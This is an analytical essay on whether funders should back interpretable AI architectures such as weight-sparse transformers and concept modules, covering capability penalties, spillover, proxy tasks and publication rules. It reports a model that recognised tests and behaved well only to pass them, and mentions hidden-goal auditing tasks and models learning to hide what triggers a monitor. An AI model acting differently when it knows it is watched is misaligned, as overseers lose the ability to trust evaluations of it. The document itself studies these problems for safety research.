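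An affordable auditor would also usually be less capable than the model it checks. With equal training compute and a multiplier of 100, it would be 1.7 years behind. Checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it, so some audits don't need equal capability, but others do, particularly if the ordinary model might be hiding something.

OpenAI's plans for its sparse models mostly follow this route. OpenAI considers dense models fundamentally more efficient to deploy. Gao and colleagues hope to build a sparse model at the level of GPT-3 as a research tool, and they think that fully understanding it could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition.

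A project of that size looks expensive but possible. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so a weight-sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ if the estimated multiplier held at that scale. Even the upper figure is below the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The developer would only have to train the model once, and no customer would have to use it. Keeping such a large model readable may be harder than training it.

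Auditing also leaves Leike's other two taxes in place. Someone has to build the auditor, and waiting for its findings delays the release. A company under competitive pressure could skip the audit and still have a finished product to sell, an option it would not have if the product itself were the interpretable model.

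## What follows for funding work on interpretable architectures

For a funder, the overall value of interpretable architectures matters less than what one more grant would change. That depends on what companies and other funders would do without the grant.

### What companies leave undone

A company invests in a design when it expects to earn back the cost. It earns money from what customers pay, but not from discoveries that its competitors can read about or from preventing accidents that would harm other people. Investors may fund a design with a multiplier of 1.1 because it might still make a profit, but a design with a multiplier of 100 almost certainly won't. A company will build the second design only as research, even if the public would gain a great deal from it.

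The value of a grant is therefore roughly

grant value = chance that nobody else would pay × (safety effect − *X* × capability effect)

where *X* is the number of points of safety someone would give up to avoid one point of capability. In the invented comparison used earlier, the cheap concept module beats the costly sparse model by 0.95 to 0.54 when *X* is 1. Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody else would pay for the sparse model, and a 20 per cent chance for the module. The sparse grant is then worth 0.43 and the module grant 0.19. The order flips back if *X* is above about 1.7, because neglect multiplies a project's harm as well as its benefit.

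Companies also neglect useless work, so neglect alone is no reason to fund something. They haven't entirely neglected interpretable architectures that sacrifice capability, since OpenAI funded the weight-sparse transformers. But support inside a laboratory can be fragile. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, describes pure mechanistic interpretability as a slow bet whose payoff nobody can specify in advance, which makes it hard to win support for when people think time is short.

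An interpretable architecture that gives up substantial capability is unlikely to reach products, so a grant for it mostly produces knowledge, and the funder has to ask who would use that knowledge.

### Four projects and what each would buy

Gao and colleagues propose a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3. If an H100 chip costs 2 dollars an hour (an assumed price) and runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed, the largest model would cost between 42 million and 420 million dollars to train. Few philanthropic grants are that big, but the series can start at a much lower level. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), thinks better measures of interpretability could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, which would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, about 1/1,500 as many as GPT-3, so an ordinary grant should cover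 a sparse model of that level.

In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of an ordinary model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison is awkward, because his team built its models to be interpretable, while the 2022 team studied an ordinary one. He also says that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, so nobody is close to interpreting a whole model.

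A concept module like Steerling-8B's needs philanthropic money less. Guide Labs already has investors and wants to train a larger model, so a grant for training might only replace money the company would raise anyway. Funders could do more good by paying outsiders to test the product, for instance by checking whether suppressing a concept stops the behaviour or only the words usually associated with it.

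Faster training for sparse networks is the hardest of the four to judge. In ordinary training, each layer needs three matrix multiplications of about the same size: one to run the input forward, one to carry the error signal back, and one to calculate how to change the weights. Sparse weights can speed up the first two, but the third stays dense in Gao and colleagues' method. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only three times as fast, and a multiplier of 100 would fall to about 33. Running a finished model would benefit more, because it needs only the forward step.

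The training method has to calculate changes for all the weights to determine which will be nonzero, so it can't save computation by calculating changes only for those. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating the choice of weights or spreading it over many steps. They also tried to save memory by pruning the running averages that their optimiser keeps for every weight, but training got worse. They found a much faster way to select the largest values, by searching for a cut-off instead of sorting, but their current training method can't make full use of such kernels (the low-level programs that do the chip's arithmetic). They put research speed first because many of the necessary changes would have made experiments harder to revise quickly.

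Solving these problems would be general efficiency research. Many people with no interest in interpretability already study sparse training, which makes a grant less necessary and spillover more likely. Spillover also depends on the degree of sparsity. Gao and colleagues saw the most benefit from the Tensor Cores' built-in support for zeros when 1 to 50 per cent of weights were nonzero. That range probably also suits companies that trim ordinary models to run them cheaply. Models with under 1 per cent nonzero weights run better on the chip's slower general-purpose cores, and fewer developers would want kernels for them. A funder who wants cheaper research models without much spillover should pay for those kernels.

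The remaining option is to measure the penalty properly by training a copy of Steerling-8B without the concept module. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, so at the same assumed price the copy would need about $107,000 of chip time, plus the cost of engineers and data. Comparing the two would show the module's effect more clearly than the comparison with six unrelated models did. A company that sells the interpretable version has little reason to pay for a copy that might outperform it. The experiment would not directly improve any model, so its capability spillover should be very small. With only one pair of runs, a chance difference could look like a small penalty, so the grant should also cover repeated pairs at smaller sizes.

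| Project | Expected safety use | Capability spillover | Need for a grant | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the penalty with matched compute | Indirect: shows which designs developers could afford | Very low, because no model improves | High: sellers gain little from the test, and it is cheap | Fund first |
| Sparse models as objects of study | Potentially large, if lessons reach ordinary models | Low to moderate, through knowledge | High for small models, but the GPT-3 level is too expensive for most funders | Fund in stages |
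| Faster sparse kernels and training | Indirect: makes research models cheaper | Highest of the four, because others can use the software | Moderate: efficiency researchers already work on it | Fund for extreme sparsity only |
| Concept modules at scale | Modest, because they explain only the last step | Low while the multiplier stays above 1 | Low for training, higher for independent tests | Fund the tests |

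I would be least confident about the second row, where nearly everything depends on lessons transferring from sparse models to dense ones.

### The pragmatic turn

Many interpretability researchers would rather spend the money on ordinary models than on interpretable architectures. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest method first, and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. Nanda, the team's leader, also discusses the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), using an example from Anthropic.

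Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted that difference from its activations while it ran. This made the model less aware of being tested, and its misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more research effort, did no better.

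In August 2025 Potts had no safety success to cite, and this result comes close to being one. It fixed an evaluation, though not the model. Some of the 8 per cent might also be a side effect of interfering with the activations, a problem the DeepMind team itself raises about this kind of experiment. Still, the method needed no special architecture and cost almost nothing compared with training a sparse GPT-3.

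If partial understanding is usually enough, sparse models lose much of their value, because their main advantage is a more complete explanation. The DeepMind team also sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for frontier use, though it acknowledges some progress. That judgement predates Steerling-8B and may be too harsh on designs that explain only the last step, but it fits the evidence on weight-sparse transformers well.

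One of the team's proxy tasks would make a good test of the alternative. Researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and auditors who don't know the goal try to find it. A funder could fund this task on a sparse model and a dense model of equal loss, letting the auditors use any post-hoc tool on the dense one. If the auditors did no better with the sparse model, there would be little reason to build a larger one.

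Gao argues for going further by comparing understanding to a debugger. A programmer who inserts print statements gets a few clues at a time and may form the wrong picture, while a debugger shows several mistaken assumptions at once. He also thinks that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when a new kind of AI will break it. One commenter on his essay adds that training a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide whatever sets off the signal. Deeper understanding might make this harder, or let developers fix the cause instead.

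Another commenter replies that no person could fully understand an AI system, because it contains too much detail about the world. Even a looser explanation is difficult to check, since other parts of a network can compensate when researchers disable one. This is a strong objection to a grant that promises complete understanding, but a weaker one to a grant for small sparse models that researchers use to learn how circuits are built. The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious work to stop either, and calls it one bet among several. Because the team has left that work, a grant for it is more likely to matter.

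### Post-hoc tools for frontier models

Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and that he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Probes can monitor a model that people already use, which no sparse transformer can do.

If probes and similar tools turn out to be sufficient, sparse models could still help test them. Researchers know part of a sparse model's circuitry in detail, so they could check whether a post-hoc tool finds the same mechanism. Gao and colleagues suggest something similar, using bridges to study superposition and interference weights in dense models. But small models are enough for this work, so it doesn't require one at the level of GPT-3.

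Post-hoc tools do not necessarily have less spillover than interpretable architectures. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, is developing what it calls intentional design, which uses interpretability to steer a model's training, and hopes to change how people build AI. If this method can show developers what a model is learning early enough to correct it, they could use it to prevent deception or to waste less compute, and no capability penalty would discourage either use.

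### Cammarata's claim that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped found the study of circuits, published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He argues that most neurons in ordinary networks do one understandable thing, and that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. Researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

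In the passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata says a neuron usually starts with one meaning and adds related ones, which he calls recursive generalization. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another detected "pr" and encoded web addresses, which looked like random characters until he decoded them into "pr" words.

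He supports this with preliminary audits. In Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function. A pole seems to mean one direction, positive or negative, in which a neuron can respond. Another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error from sampling is about 4 percentage points. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7 per cent of the same model's neurons.

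Mowshowitz warns against reading this as a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent, because the figures are not comparable. Nanda thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and he still sees several unrelated meanings in some of its examples. He called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the outlook for interpretability. Some people at OpenAI were much more excited, and one thought the work might be remembered as a major moment in the history of science.

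One danger is that a clever person can find something in common between almost any set of things. Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that all of them are manufactured in Italy. That might be what the neuron represents, or it might just be something the items happen to share. Gao's essay describes a test that could help to distinguish these cases. Researchers predict a neuron's activations from the written explanation alone, substitute the predictions for the real values in the model, and measure how much worse it performs. A vague explanation should do badly. Goodfire plans a technical companion paper, and results on a test like this would be more useful than another list of examples.

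Even accurate descriptions of individual neurons would not explain what they do in combination. Nanda's example is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs, and each neuron has 3,200 weights linking it to the rest of the network. Weight-sparse training reduces these connections, so it would keep some of its value if Cammarata were right. He expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, though, because understanding each neuron limits what its neighbours could mean.

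His claim would also change how we interpret the capability penalty. If ordinary networks rarely pack unrelated concepts together, a readable network loses little by keeping them apart. More of the measured penalty would come from chips, training methods and the removal of useful connections. The penalty for readable networks might be smaller than it now looks, but the networks might also be less necessary. Large sparse training runs can reasonably wait for the companion paper, but the matched measurements need not wait because they are useful whether or not he is right.

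If he is right, spillover through knowledge could grow quickly too. A map of what every neuron in a leading model does would help people find the sources of deception and help engineers find whatever the model does badly.

### What grantees should publish

Nate Soares, who expects interpretability to produce capability gains before it provides safety, has argued that researchers should share dangerous insights only within closed groups. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan favour judging each result by whether it would do more for safety or for capability. Nanda replied that barriers to publication do more harm than good.

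For most work on interpretable architectures, I find Nanda's view the most convincing. Safety researchers are spread over many organisations, so closed sharing would slow them down, but a large company can repeat an important experiment by itself. Reviewers would also have trouble identifying dangerous findings, and might well have cleared the early work on induction heads. But Soares's argument gets stronger as interpretability gets more powerful, so a rule that suits today's modest results might not work for a full account of how a leading model reasons.

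The four projects need different release rules. Withholding a measurement of the penalty would achieve little. Gao and colleagues have already released their sparse models, the circuits they found and code for viewing them, so keeping that line of work private now would protect little. There is more reason to withhold software for sparse training, because anyone can run it the day it is released. A funder who worries about spillover should agree with the grantee on what to release before the work starts, since a researcher with a finished result has a strong incentive to publish it.

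### Calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, listed more transparent architectures among the research areas in its 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals, which has since closed. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the US military's research agency, but did not single out architectures.

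A future call for proposals could improve the evidence at little cost by requiring every applicant who proposes an interpretable architecture to also train an ordinary model with the same compute and data. The grant would pay for both runs, and the applicant would agree in advance to publish the comparison whatever the result.
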